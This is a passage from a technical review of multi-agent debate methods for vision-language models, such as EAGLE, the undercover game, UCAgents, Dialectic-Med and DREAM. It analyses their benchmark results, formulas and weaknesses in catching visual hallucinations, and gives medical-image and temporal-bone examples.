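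$$\text{Align}_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[\text{Cov}_{i \to j} = 1] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{Cov}_{j \to i} = 1] \times J(q, c_i, c_j)$$

The group is aligned only if every pair is.

Suppose three agents examine the temporal bone photograph. Agents 1 and 2 each draw a 100-by-100-pixel box around the white rectangle, with one box 20 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the ratio is 0.67 and the boxes match. Agent 3 draws the same box as agent 1 and adds a second one around the bone. Agents 1 and 2 claim the rectangle is a surgical clamp, while agent 3 claims it is a specimen label next to a dissected bone.

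| Pair | Coverage, first to second | Coverage, second to first | Claims compatible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1/2 | No | No |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/2 | No | No |

EAGLE would continue this debate even if all three agents had chosen the same option. But the only two aligned agents are the ones that misread the label. If agent 3 had also boxed only the rectangle and called it a clamp, all three would have been aligned.

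### Early exit, revision and arbitration

If the agents all give the same answer and their evidence is aligned, EAGLE returns that answer after the first round. Otherwise, it starts a revision round in which each agent receives everyone's boxes and claims and a summary of which pairs disagree, in addition to the usual debate information. The agents are instructed to treat their peers' output as a reference, not an authority, and to change an answer only because of something they newly verify in the image.

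The boxes show an agent which parts of the image its peers used. In one example, the agents were asked the color of a backpack. Qwen3-VL-32B mistook a white chair for the backpack and answered "white", while the other two agents boxed the real backpack and answered "gray". After receiving their boxes, Qwen3-VL-32B re-examined the image and changed its answer to "gray".

If the agents still lack aligned agreement after the revision, EAGLE goes through the answers from most to fewest votes and picks the first with at least two supporters, all aligned with one another. If no answer qualifies, it picks the one with the most votes. It breaks ties in favor of the answer from the strongest individual model that drew a box.

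With three agents, this rule cannot stop a majority with inconsistent evidence from winning, although that is its purpose. Only one answer can have two supporters, and if their evidence doesn't match, that answer still wins because it has the most votes. The rule therefore differs from a majority vote only when all three agents give different answers. An aligned pair could defeat a larger group only if there were at least five agents. A unanimous answer with mismatched evidence also becomes final if the agents repeat it in round 2. EAGLE makes the agents look again when their evidence doesn't match, but it never withholds an answer.

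### What EAGLE achieved

The table compares EAGLE with ordinary debate among the same three models and with a vote over three attempts by Qwen3-VL-32B, the strongest of those models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | Debate with a vote | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (objects and relations) | 49.70% | 57.50% | 60.30% |
| MME (perception and cognition) | 84.20% | 85.20% | 87.90% |
| V\*Bench (small details in crowded images) | 27.23% | 28.27% | 32.98% |
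| WhatsUp (spatial relations) | 93.10% | 96.40% | 99.20% |
| MMVP (easily confused image pairs) | 75.33% | 77.67% | 80.33% |
| MC-Bench (finding a target across two images) | 68.60% | 72.80% | 75.40% |
| Average | 66.36% | 69.64% | 72.69% |

EAGLE scored 3.05 points higher on average than debate with a vote. The improvement is probably real, because EAGLE did better on all six benchmarks and the standard error is about 1.1 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. EAGLE also beat DART, a debate method that uses outside visual tools and averaged 70.15%. But on V\*Bench, GLM-4.6V-Flash alone scored 33.51%, slightly more than the group with EAGLE.

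The comparison somewhat favors EAGLE. Wang and colleagues set the overlap threshold and the number of rounds to the values that worked best in their own experiments. EAGLE was most accurate with one revision round and became less accurate with more. The competing debates could run for three rounds in total, and the extra round may have lowered their accuracy too.

EAGLE averaged 4.087 model calls per question. The first round uses three calls and a revision uses three more, so about 36% of questions went to a second round.

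Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured average accuracy on GQA, MME, WhatsUp and MC-Bench.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full EAGLE | 80.70% |
| Without choosing the type of evidence | 77.52% |
| Without boxes, keeping the written descriptions | 77.45% |
| Without early exit | 79.20% |
| With a plain vote instead of arbitration | 79.30% |
| Revision without the agent's own earlier output | 78.32% |
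| Revision without the peers' output | 78.70% |
| Revision without the summary of disagreements | 78.85% |

Ordinary debate with a vote averages 77.98% on the same four benchmarks, so EAGLE loses its whole advantage over it without the boxes, or without the instructions on what to box. Removing the early exit lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, which suggests that when agents already have aligned agreement, another round changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

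The 1.4 points for arbitration are harder to explain. With three agents, arbitration matters only in a three-way split, which should hardly occur on MME's yes-or-no questions. Yet accuracy on MME also fell, from 87.9% to 86.5%. The small language model may have failed to recognize some answers as equivalent, or the figure may reflect differences between runs.

It is also unclear how much of EAGLE's gain comes from comparing the models' evidence. In another example, three models were asked whether a picture of part of a keyboard showed the letter J, which it did not. In ordinary debate, two of them answered yes in round 1, apparently because they assumed a complete keyboard. Under EAGLE's instructions, the same two answered no before reading anything from their peers. Having to state and box the evidence may have been enough to make them look properly. A single model with the same instructions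 would be a useful comparison, but Wang and colleagues did not include one.

Any such benefit depends on the order in which a model writes its claim, boxes and answer. In round 1, the required output format puts the claim and boxes before the answer. In the revision round, the answer comes first, so unless the model reasons beforehand, it chooses boxes to suit an answer it has already given.

Noticing a possible error also does not guarantee that the agents will correct it. EAGLE got 59 of the 300 MMVP questions wrong. In the pilot, only 15 wrong answers had unanimous agreement and matching boxes. If the number was similar in the full test, about three quarters of EAGLE's errors went to a second round that failed to fix them.

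### Looking in the right place and misreading it

Boxes help most when an agent looks at the wrong object, as with the white chair, and less when it looks at the right object but misreads it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared models' internal attention with image regions that people had marked as the evidence for an answer. In the deeper layers, models from four families attended more to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when they answered incorrectly.

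*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows the same thing on a simpler task, naming letters in the panels of an image. The model was right 98% of the time, and most of its errors were letters that appeared nowhere in the image, such as an O in place of a Q. In 97.6% of these errors, it attended to the correct panel. Similarly, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the legs of three-legged animals and still miscounted them. Agents that make such errors could draw nearly identical boxes.

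Some of these errors should be correctable, because the model may have encoded the information it needs, and a second look could in principle recover it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) searched the internal values of two models for the evidence needed to answer questions about attributes such as color and shape. They estimate that LLaVA-1.6-7B had encoded the evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70.0%.

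A box also does not prove that the answer depended on the boxed region. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* tests this dependence by blurring the region a question is about and measuring how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the questions. A debate system could apply the same test by blurring the regions each agent boxed and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, it probably depended little on those regions.

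However, such a test would not reliably detect wrong answers. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 15% of the questions where blurring had the least effect and on 25% of those where it had the most.

### Giving one agent an altered image

Researchers who alter an image know what changed, so they can test whether the agents notice. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) turns this into a debate method. The method borrows from a party game in which players try to work out which of them has received different information. (Div-MAD, whose lead author is also named Liang, is by a different team.)

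1. A language model decides what kind of change suits the question. For a "how many" question, it changes the number of objects.
2. The system lists the objects in the picture, picks a target, and has an image editor make the change.
3. Software scores how natural the new image looks and how similar it is to the original, and repeats the edit if the score is too low.
4. One agent, the "undercover" agent, receives the altered image, and the others receive the original. Each explains what it sees, while the undercover agent tries not to stand out.
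5. The agents vote on who is undercover, and the one with the most votes leaves. Once the undercover agent is out, the rest answer the original question together.

Agent $i$ votes for the agent $j$ with the highest suspicion score:

$$V_i = \arg\max_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\, \phi_k^{ij}$$

The four values of $\phi$ measure how inconsistent agent $j$'s reasoning is, how far it departs from the other agents, how accurate its visual details are, and whether it sounds vague or defensive. The weights $w_k$ set how much each value counts.

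The system chooses which agent is undercover and gives it an altered image. Liang and colleagues describe undercover agents as those that suffer from hallucinations, but an agent that accurately describes an altered image isn't hallucinating. The game's known answer is which agent received the altered image, so it doesn't establish which of the other agents has misread the original.

The vote could also remove the wrong agent. Suppose three agents have the original photograph, and two mistake a specimen label for a clamp while the third identifies it correctly. The third agent's disagreement with the majority would count against it. Liang and colleagues report that only about 5% of undercover agents remained by the third or fourth round, but they don't report how often the group voted out an agent with the original image.

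The score for edited images also has a weakness. Part of it rewards similarity to the original, so an edit that changes nothing would do very well on that part, even though it would leave the agents no difference to find.

The next table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and then for InternVL3-14B. The HallusionBench figures average three accuracy measures.

| Benchmark | One model | Debate with a vote | Debate with a judge | Undercover game |
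|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 45.0% / 59.8% | 44.7% / 55.2% | 47.4% / 60.2% | 50.3% / 60.7% |
| MMStar | 61.2% / 68.7% | 57.4% / 62.9% | 62.3% / 68.9% | 63.8% / 69.1% |
| HallusionBench | 46.4% / 55.1% | 37.8% / 55.2% | 50.2% / 56.4% | 53.8% / 58.0% |
| POPE | 87.4% / 89.3% | 80.0% / 89.4% | 85.2% / 89.6% | 88.4% / 90.1% |

The game scored highest every time, but its lead over debate with a judge was much smaller for the larger model. With InternVL3-14B, the game led by 0.2 points on MMStar, or three of its 1,500 questions.

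Most of the gain on MMMU did not depend on the altered images. Without them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, leaving it about 4 points above the single model. They mattered more on HallusionBench, where removing them lowered the score by 3.6 points. As with EAGLE, more discussion did not help much. Accuracy on MMMU was 47.9% with no exchange before the vote, 50.3% after one round and 47.6% after three.

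Showing the same agent both versions of an image would be a more direct way to detect a misreading. If its description stays the same where the image has changed, it probably isn't reading that part. This test would resemble the X-ray swaps in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, but with a smaller change. For medical images, though, the editor would have to produce a realistic finding, and a general measure of naturalness can't show whether an edited scan makes medical sense.

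### Checking at the first handoff

A false statement is easiest to check while it is still a simple observation. One agent may write that there is a clamp at the edge of a photograph. A second infers that the photograph shows an operation, and a third concludes that the surgical view supports option B. Anyone with the photograph can check the first statement by looking at one small area, but the third doesn't mention the clamp.

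Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in text. Four agents wrote financial reports in sequence. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned them into prose, and the fourth reviewed the result. Only the first could read the filings. After the first agent's step, the researchers planted 346 errors across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

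GPT-4o then looked for errors at each stage without knowing the true figures. It detected 72.0% of them after the first agent, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% after the fourth, a fall of 21.1 points.

Part of this fall may come from errors that dropped out of the text, which can't mislead the reader but also can't be detected. In a later experiment with a different model, about 39% of the planted errors were missing from the final reports even though nobody had checked them.

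In that experiment, software compared the figures with known correct values at each of the three handoffs and passed corrections to the next agent. With these checks, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks and 58.4% with a single check at the end. The difference between checking at each handoff and checking only at the end exaggerates the effect of timing, because no agent followed the final check to correct the errors it reported.

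The results for the individual checks are more informative:

| Check | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| After the first agent | 75.4% |
| After the second agent | 51.7% |
| After the third agent | 10.7% |
| At least one of the three | 76.9% |

The second and third checks caught only 5 of the 85 errors that the first had missed. Singh and Pawar also propose a formula that multiplies the shares missed at each handoff:

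$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

All three checks missed 23.1% of the errors, more than they would have if they failed independently, because an error that escaped the first check usually escaped the others too. Repeating the same check therefore adds little, just as agents that share a weakness gain little from checking one another.

The first check to detect an error rejected a correct figure in only 1 of 266 cases, but in about a third of cases the next agent removed the wrong number without inserting the right one. The reports were also less internally consistent, scoring 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 when the only check came at the end. Similarly, a system that deletes "surgical clamp" from a discussion should replace it with "specimen label", or at least say that the object is unidentified.

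The argument for checking early should also apply to images, but the 75.4% should not. The software in the financial experiment had the correct figures to compare with, and no such list exists for what a new image shows. A vision-language model would have to do the checking, and it can misread the image too. Such checks might catch only some of the errors. In the MedAgentAudit study, discarding every analysis that the auditor flagged would have lowered the share with an unsupported observation only from about 16% to about 10%.

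Late checks may also work better with images than they did in the financial pipeline, where the later agents could not read the filings. Agents in a debate usually keep the image and can look at it again. The pipeline is most comparable to a debate in which a synthesizer or judge receives only the written reports.

At the first handoff, a different model could describe the region inside EAGLE's box for each claim without having read the claim. Software would then compare the description with the claim. Lai and Huang found that GPT-5.1 did better when it described an image before reading a false sentence about it, which is some reason to keep the claim hidden. The check would catch a misread label if the second model recognized labels. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Singh and Pawar tested such a check.

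### When every agent has the same blind spot

All these methods look for a difference between agents, between two versions of an image, or between a claim and a second reading of it. If every model makes the same mistake, there may be no difference to find. For example, three agents could all box the white rectangle, describe it as a clamp and choose option B, and EAGLE would then stop after the first round.

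Even with three different models, the pilot produced 15 aligned but wrong answers. MMVP makes such answers more likely because its image pairs exploit a weakness of CLIP. But models with different encoders can share weaknesses too. The six models in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* use several kinds of encoder, yet they tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same questions. Bugaud likewise found that 17 models amounted to only about three independent voters.

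Altering the image helps only if the change affects the detail that the agents misread and at least one agent can see the change. If no agent can tell five spots from six, the undercover agent will describe the same animal as everyone else.

To catch a shared misreading, a system needs information that the agents lack. For chest X-rays, this could come from a classifier trained on labeled images, such as the RAD-DINO system that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. Its accuracy was modest, so it would raise many false alarms and miss many errors. A radiologist would be more reliable, but the system would need a way to choose which unanimous answers to send for review.

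## Debate rules that limit the spread of visual errors

Detecting a false description helps only if it changes the rest of the debate. Researchers have also tried to change the debate rules so that a false description reaches fewer agents or affects the answer less, even if it goes undetected. ViF does this by adding vision tokens to the text that agents exchange. Other methods shorten that text, forbid agents to change their answers, draw objections from the image, or restore answers that peers may have talked an agent out of. Like removing connections between agents, any of these rules can also block corrections.

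### Passing on less of the message

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, made an early attempt of this kind. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is here the same as a vision-language model.) Two debaters and a judge answered POPE's questions about whether an object is in a picture. The researchers told debater A to describe only what it was sure of, and debater B to use its imagination and infer objects from their surroundings. The debate then went as follows:

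1. Both debaters answer alone.
2. If A claims that the object is there, it answers further questions about the object's color, shape and size, its location, and what is next to it.
3. B receives A's description of the object but not its location, and judges whether A is right.
4. A receives B's full reply and reconsiders.
5. If they still disagree, the judge reads everything and decides.

B receives only part of the message because the researchers found that it adopted A's answer too easily when it received the full message. In their example, the picture shows a Stormtrooper, a soldier from *Star Wars*, holding a handbag, which A identified as a TV. B still answered "handbag" when it received only the color and shape, but it quickly changed its answer to "TV" when it received the full message, which included a lot of false information about the location.

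This is a single example, and Lin and colleagues do not report how often full and partial messages mislead a debater. The false location, the length of the message or chance could each explain the difference.

Models at the time may also have been especially bad at locating objects. They did so poorly that the researchers asked only whether an object was in the center or in one of the four corners. In EAGLE, which uses newer models, agents exchange boxes, and the method loses its advantage over ordinary debate without them. What agents should leave out of their messages therefore depends on what the models tend to get wrong. In the temporal bone case, the agent misidentified a real object, so it should have left out the word "clamp". A message that mentioned only a white rectangle would have directed the other agents to the right spot without suggesting what was there. POPE's questions already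 name the object, so a debate about them could not have hidden the name.

The table shows results for POPE's hardest setting, in which the absent objects would fit the scene. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so the two error rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Absent objects reported as present | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
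| Gemini-Pro-Vision alone | 82.2% | 10.6% | 25.1% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision, questioning itself | 82.9% | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision, debate | 84.4% | 12.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 83.0% | 12.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, questioning itself | 84.1% | 8.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 85.9% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

Debate raised accuracy by two to three points with both models, but for opposite reasons. GPT-4o almost stopped reporting absent objects and missed more of the real ones. Gemini-Pro-Vision found more of the real objects and reported absent ones slightly more often. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that debate reduced false descriptions.

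The questions a model generates for itself account for about a third of each gain. The study does not include a vote among several answers, so the rest could come from the exchange between debaters or from the additional model calls.

Errors in the POPE benchmark also affected the scores. After the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases, GPT-4o's accuracy without debate rose from 85.8% to 91.2% in the easiest setting. Debate had raised accuracy on the uncorrected version by only two points.

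Most of the open models that Lin and colleagues tried could not take part in debate, because some did not follow the instructions and others agreed with their opponent almost immediately.

### Forbidding agents to change their answers

*UCAgents* proposes a medical team in which no agent may change its answer. All the agents have the image, and the procedure has up to five steps:

1. Two copies of a model answer separately.
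2. If they agree, a supervisor compares their reports with the image and gives its own answer. If that answer is the same, the case ends.
3. If the first two agents disagree with each other, or the supervisor disagrees with them, two critics take over. Each looks for flaws in one of the competing answers.
4. A leader asks each critic one question, and the critics reply without changing their position.
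5. The leader decides. It may choose an answer that nobody has proposed.

Each competing answer gets one critic regardless of how many agents support it, so a majority cannot win by numbers alone. The two initial agents also cannot mislead each other. But the supervisor, the critics and the leader all read the earlier reports, so a false description can still influence the agent that makes the final decision.

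With GPT-4, the team of agents scored 71.3% on PathVQA and 60.3% on chest X-ray questions from MIMIC-CXR-VQA. It beat MDAgents by 6 and 4 points respectively, and a single agent that voted over several attempts by 10 and 9. The team cost about five times as much as a single answer and an eighth as much as MDAgents. Voting also costs several times as much as a single answer, so the team beat the voting agent at close to equal cost.

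Open models gained too, especially the weaker ones. Average accuracy over four medical benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 56.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 68.0% to 71.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The baseline was a single answer, so voting among several answers might have produced some of the same gain.

When the supervisor confirmed the first two agents' answer, the team was right 73.5% of the time on PathVQA, compared with 61.4% for a single agent on the same cases. The supervisor's review can't explain this difference, because both agents had already given the final answer. Requiring agreement filters out some random mistakes, as a vote does, and the agents' prompts may have been better than the single agent's.

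The supervisor mattered more when it rejected a shared answer. In those cases, the team's final answer was correct 62.4% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a single agent. This is the study's best evidence that the team can break a false consensus.

When the leader did not question the critics, accuracy with LLaVA-7B on VQA-RAD fell from 61.0% to 45.4%, about what the model scored on its own. Among the cases that reached the critics, it fell from 63.2% to 36.0%. One question to each critic seems too small a change to explain such large drops. The questions may have made the agents look at the image again, or they may only have helped a small model follow complicated instructions.

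### Why more text cannot reduce the information

*UCAgents* justifies these restrictions with information theory. It starts from Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum for the error rate $P_e$:

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y) - I(Y; \mathcal{I}) - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{H}|}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ before any evidence, $I(Y; \mathcal{I})$ is the information that all the available material provides about $Y$, and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible answers. More information lowers the minimum. The paper then argues that a long debate adds distracting text $M$ to the image $V$, so $I(Y; V, M) \le I(Y; V)$.

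The chain rule for information, which the paper also uses, implies the reverse:

$$I(Y; V, M) = I(Y; V) + I(Y; M \mid V) \ge I(Y; V)$$

The last term can't be negative, because a perfect reader could always ignore the debate. At worst, the text adds nothing.

The inequality also places no limit on the error rate for yes-or-no questions, which are common in PathVQA. With two possible answers, $H(Y)$ is at most 1 bit, so the right-hand side is zero or negative.

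The underlying worry is still reasonable, because real models read imperfectly and extra text can distract them. But Fano's inequality can't establish how models behave. That requires measurements, such as those of attention by Yu and colleagues.

### What the supervisor can miss

The supervisor is instructed to examine the image first and then the reports, but its prompt contains both from the start, so the reports can influence how it describes the image. The team could avoid this by having the supervisor describe the image in a separate call before it sees the reports, as Lai and Huang did.

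*UCAgents* describes a failure in which the question asked whether a slide showed branching papillae, which are finger-like growths, covered by a single layer of cells with "ground-glass nuclei". Both initial agents reported these features, although the slide did not show them. The supervisor confirmed the features, and the case ended. The question had named every feature the agents claimed to see, and the ban on changing answers made no difference because no agent disagreed.

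A false description can also survive in a case that counts as a success. One question asked whether a brain scan showed the upper or the lower part of the brain. One agent called the scan a CT, and another called it a type of MRI. The critics repeated that it was a CT, but the leader wrote "MRI" in the final report. At least one of these labels must be wrong, but none of the agents pointed out the contradiction. The team's answer was correct, so the paper presents the case as an example of reasoning that stays close to the visual evidence.

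In another success, the first two agents found no mass in a chest X-ray, but the supervisor then reported a small nodule at the base of the right lung. The final answer, that there was a mass, was correct. However, the reference answer is just "yes" and gives no location, so it does not prove that the supervisor saw the mass.

The study also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge how much of the important visual evidence each team mentioned. The LLaVA-based team mentioned 79.2%, compared with 64.2% for MDAgents. Because this score only measures omissions, it doesn't show how often the agents made up visual details.

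Finally, the team has no way to decline a question. In one case, a critic warned that an X-ray's quality was too poor to judge the lungs. The leader wrote that the lungs appeared normal, but answered "yes" when asked whether they were abnormal.

### Requiring a challenge from the image

A critic can invent objections as easily as the first agent can invent findings. *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026) therefore requires the critic to search the image for evidence. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should test a claim by trying to refute it.

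1. A proponent suggests a diagnosis, such as pneumonia.
2. An opponent describes something the image might show if the diagnosis were wrong, such as clear lungs.
3. PubMedCLIP, a medical model that compares text with images, scores how well this description matches each region.
4. If the match is too weak, the debate ends. Otherwise, the opponent uses the best-matching regions to argue against the diagnosis.
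5. A mediator assesses the argument and gives the proponent feedback, and the proponent revises its diagnosis.

The debate lasts at most three turns. In one example, the proponent diagnosed pneumonia and described patches of dense lung tissue that were not there. The opponent pointed out that the left side of the diaphragm was raised, a sign that the lung has lost volume. The proponent changed its diagnosis to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the report no longer mentioned the false patches.

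The strength of a challenge depends on the similarity $s_i$ between the opponent's description and each region $i$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \alpha_r$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the best match, and $R$ is the set of best-matching regions. The debate continues if $S$ is at least 0.3.

The weights $\alpha_i$ in this formula always add up to 1, so they show where the description fits best but not whether it fits at all. If an image had only two regions, similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same weights as 0.9 and 0.7. An opponent looking for something that isn't in the image could therefore still produce a strong challenge. Requiring a minimum similarity would help prevent this.

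The table shows accuracy for a single model that reasons step by step and then for Dialectic-Med with the same model.

| Model | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MIMIC-CXR-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.5% / 70.4% | 58.3% / 64.2% | 52.2% / 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% / 78.2% | 66.6% / 70.1% | 65.0% / 72.5% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 75.2% / 79.6% | 67.3% / 71.5% | 66.4% / 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.4% / 80.5% | 68.9% / 72.3% | 68.1% / 76.3% |

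The gains are largest on the chest X-ray questions in the last column, which Lu and Su had filtered to keep difficult cases with several plausible diagnoses. With GPT-4o, the debate used 3.8 times as many tokens as a single answer. The study does not compare the debate with a vote among four single answers, which would use about as many tokens.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different scores for the single agent. In the main comparison, GPT-4o scored 74.3% on VQA-RAD and 65.0% on the X-ray questions. In the test that removes parts of the method, the single agent scored 66.5% and 60.5%. The higher scores seem more plausible, because the method scored 66.1% on the X-ray questions when the researchers raised the threshold for a challenge to 0.6, which made it behave much like a single agent.

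The most useful result for debate design is that a version whose opponent argued without searching the image scored lower than a version with no opponent. On the X-ray questions, it scored 63.2%, compared with 67.0% with no opponent and 72.5% for the full method. On VQA-RAD, the scores were 69.3%, 72.9% and 78.2%, respectively. An opponent that must object without visual evidence apparently does more harm than good, which fits the poor results of forced opposition in M3MAD-Bench.

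Lu and Su also measured false findings directly, using a medical version of CHAIR on the X-ray questions.

| Method | Sentences with a false finding | Findings that are false | Radiologists' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 18.4% | 12.1% | 3.42 |
| MedVCD (changes how one model picks its words) | 14.2% | 9.8% | 3.85 |
| Dialectic-Med with GPT-4o | 10.7% | 6.5% | 4.33 |

Three radiologists rated how faithful the explanations were to the image without knowing which method had produced them. Their rating is consistent with the automatic measures, which makes the reduction more credible. These figures cover only the final explanations, so they don't measure how many false findings came up during the debate or whether the agents passed them on.

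Accuracy and the share of false findings did not always change together. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1, the opponent challenged more diagnoses, including many correct ones. Accuracy on the X-ray questions fell from 72.5% to 68.4%, but the share of false findings rose only from 6.5% to 6.8%.

The search depends on what PubMedCLIP can recognize. Lu and Su warn that it may miss nodules smaller than 3 millimeters and signs of rare diseases, in which case the debate ends and the first diagnosis stands. A specimen label might cause the same problem, since it is not a medical finding. The opponent also challenges the diagnosis, not each observation behind it. A false observation can therefore survive if it leads an agent to the right diagnosis, because the image may contain nothing that contradicts that diagnosis.

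### Calling in tools when agents disagree

DART, the tool-based debate that Wang and colleagues compared with EAGLE, brings in outside visual tools when agents disagree. A separately trained tool, such as an object detector, could determine whether the photograph shows a clamp without relying on any agent's description. But the tool must have learned to recognize the relevant objects, and a detector trained on everyday pictures may not recognize surgical instruments.

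In that comparison, DART was only half a point more accurate than ordinary debate with a vote. The comparison did not measure false descriptions.

A tool that runs only when agents disagree never checks a mistake they all share. Such mistakes made up 40% of the majority vote's errors in the pilot by Wang and colleagues. Running the tools on every question would remove this limit but require more computation.

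### Restoring answers that agents gave up

*DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) tracks each agent's certainty across rounds to try to recover correct answers that agents abandon under pressure from their peers. The method can be added to several existing kinds of debate.

Its uncertainty score is the average negative log-likelihood of the words (strictly, the tokens) in an agent's response:

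$$U = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th of the $n$ tokens in its response. If the probabilities of four tokens are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is $(0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.69)/4 \approx 0.28$. A lower score means the response was more predictable to the model.

DREAM uses the score twice. Before the debate, each agent answers the question using the image at a different resolution, such as half, normal or double size. The system discards these answers but compares their scores to decide which versions of the image each agent will receive. If only one agent is confident, for instance, all of them get the image at that agent's resolution. If none is, they all get every version. A higher resolution could make the print on a specimen label readable, but it also adds vision tokens that may distract the model.

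The second use comes after the last round, $R$. For each agent, the system finds the earlier round with the lowest score and restores the answer from that round if

$$U^{(R)} - \min_{r<R} U^{(r)} > 0.5\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that agent's scores during the debate. A judge then receives one answer from each agent. Restored answers come first in the prompt, with an instruction to give them the same weight as the others.

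Suppose an agent writes "label" in round 1 with a score of 0.10, then adopts a peer's "clamp" with scores of 0.25 and 0.22. The standard deviation of the three scores is 0.065, so the threshold is 0.032. The score has risen by 0.12, which exceeds the threshold, so the system restores "label".

The table shows accuracy for a direct answer, ordinary debate, and ordinary debate with DREAM.

| Model | Average over six image datasets | PathVQA |
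|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.5% / 43.9% / 45.4% | 24.9% / 40.6% / 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% / 47.0% / 50.2% | 45.4% / 42.2% / 41.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7% / 48.9% / 51.4% | 52.0% / 37.4% / 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% / 43.7% / 46.9% | 39.6% / 29.4% / 41.3% |

DREAM scored higher on average than ordinary debate with all four models. On pathology images, however, answering directly still worked better than DREAM with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and much better with InternVL3-8B. With these two models, DREAM recovered only part of what debate had lost, or none of it.

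For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choosing the resolution and restoring answers each contributed 1.3 of the 3.2 points gained, and a better threshold for choosing the resolution contributed the rest. Restoring answers added less for the other two models in that test, 0.3 points for Gemma-3-4B and 0.9 for InternVL3-8B. The method used about 1.45 times as many tokens as ordinary debate. Nguyen and colleagues do not test whether using the extra tokens for more agents or votes would have helped as much.

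In one of the paper's examples, agents were asked whether a photograph showed the Ringkirche, a German church. In ordinary debate, they described pink flowers and a bumblebee. With DREAM, they described a building and answered correctly. The flowers and bumblebee have so little to do with the photograph that the agents may not have processed it at all, and low resolution seems an unlikely explanation for that.

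### When the hallucination is confident

The score measures how predictable a response is, not whether it is true. If the two words in the label example are swapped, so that an agent first writes "clamp" with a score of 0.10 and then accepts a correction to "label" with scores of 0.25 and 0.22, the method still restores "clamp". It assumes that agents are more certain when they rely on what they see than when they give in to others. Nguyen and colleagues report the effect on accuracy, but not how many of the restored answers were right.

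The assumption may not hold, because language models tend to give high probabilities to text that repeats something in their prompt. An agent that copies a peer's false description almost word for word could therefore get a lower uncertainty score than it did for its own careful description, and the system would then keep the copied answer. Averaging the score over every word in a long response also hides uncertainty about a single word.

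The rule for restoring answers also fails to account for how much certainty an agent has lost, because its threshold shrinks when the agent's scores vary less. Scores of 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 trigger a restoration, just as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 do. If an agent's scores in three rounds were random numbers drawn evenly from some range, the rule would restore an earlier answer about 60% of the time, despite no underlying change in the agent's certainty.

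Under the same assumption, changing the factor 0.5 in the rule would have little effect. The share of restored answers would be 65% with a factor of 0.1 and 53% with a factor of 1. Yet the measured accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B varied widely:

| Factor | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.2% | 43.3% | 50.2% | 47.2% | 45.3% |

Ordinary debate scored 47.0%. Of the five settings, three scored lower, one scored about the same, and only one scored higher. It is hard to see why such small changes to the rule would move accuracy by eight points. Testing the best setting on new questions would show whether its benefit for this model lasts.

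The rule for choosing the resolution is also hard to reconcile with the results. It counts an agent as confident if its score is at least one standard deviation below the group's average. With three agents, two can't both qualify unless all three scores are equal. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so an agent would need a score below 0.06. But Nguyen and colleagues report that the most common situation on MathVision was a disagreement between confident agents, which requires at least two. That result may come from a version with a fixed threshold, which they also tested.

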